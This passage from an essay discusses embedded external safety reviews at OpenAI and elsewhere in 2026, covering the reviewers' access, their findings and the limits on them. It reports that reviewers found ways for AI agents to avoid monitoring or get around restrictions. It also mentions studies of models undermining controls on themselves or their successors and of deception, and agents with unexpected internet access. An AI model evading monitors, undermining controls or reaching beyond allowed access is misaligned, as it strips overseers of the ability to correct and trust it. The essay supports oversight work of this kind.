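In 2026, OpenAI tried a closer kind of review. CNA reported that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to the company from July 21 to August 11 to examine how it monitored its internal agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and they worked on its computers, which stayed in the building.

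The two researchers found several new weaknesses, including ways for agents to avoid monitoring or get around restrictions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The public version of the 61-page report OpenAI received was a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it removed.

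In only three weeks, while OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system, two outsiders found problems that its own staff had missed, without waiting for an agent to exploit them. This is good evidence that embedded reviews are worth doing, but much weaker evidence of how many weaknesses remain.

Outsiders also investigated the Hugging Face break-in that summer. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. More access helps little if a review team is too small to read what it receives.

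OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced a larger effort with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study by a team of six of whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week check on how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which is a clear improvement on the summer's terms. OpenAI also had a reason besides learning to arrange these assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the company had agreed to independent assessments under an accord with the White House.

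Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give evaluators "employee-like access", but several researchers think the company has fallen well short. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such reviews and that it expects to deepen the reviews over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

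Companies have real reasons to limit access, since a reviewer could carry secrets to a competitor. But many early warnings probably appear in internal messages. A reviewer reading them in May might have asked why nobody had told OpenAI's leadership about the agents' unexpected internet access.

Who chooses what reviewers examine matters as much as how much access they get. Reviewers who examine only the systems a company has selected can tell it only whether those systems work. In February 2026, Anthropic had not considered its contractor platforms as a source of risk, so it probably would not have asked reviewers to examine them. Reviewers would have needed the freedom to ask for a list of every route to the model and to try some themselves.
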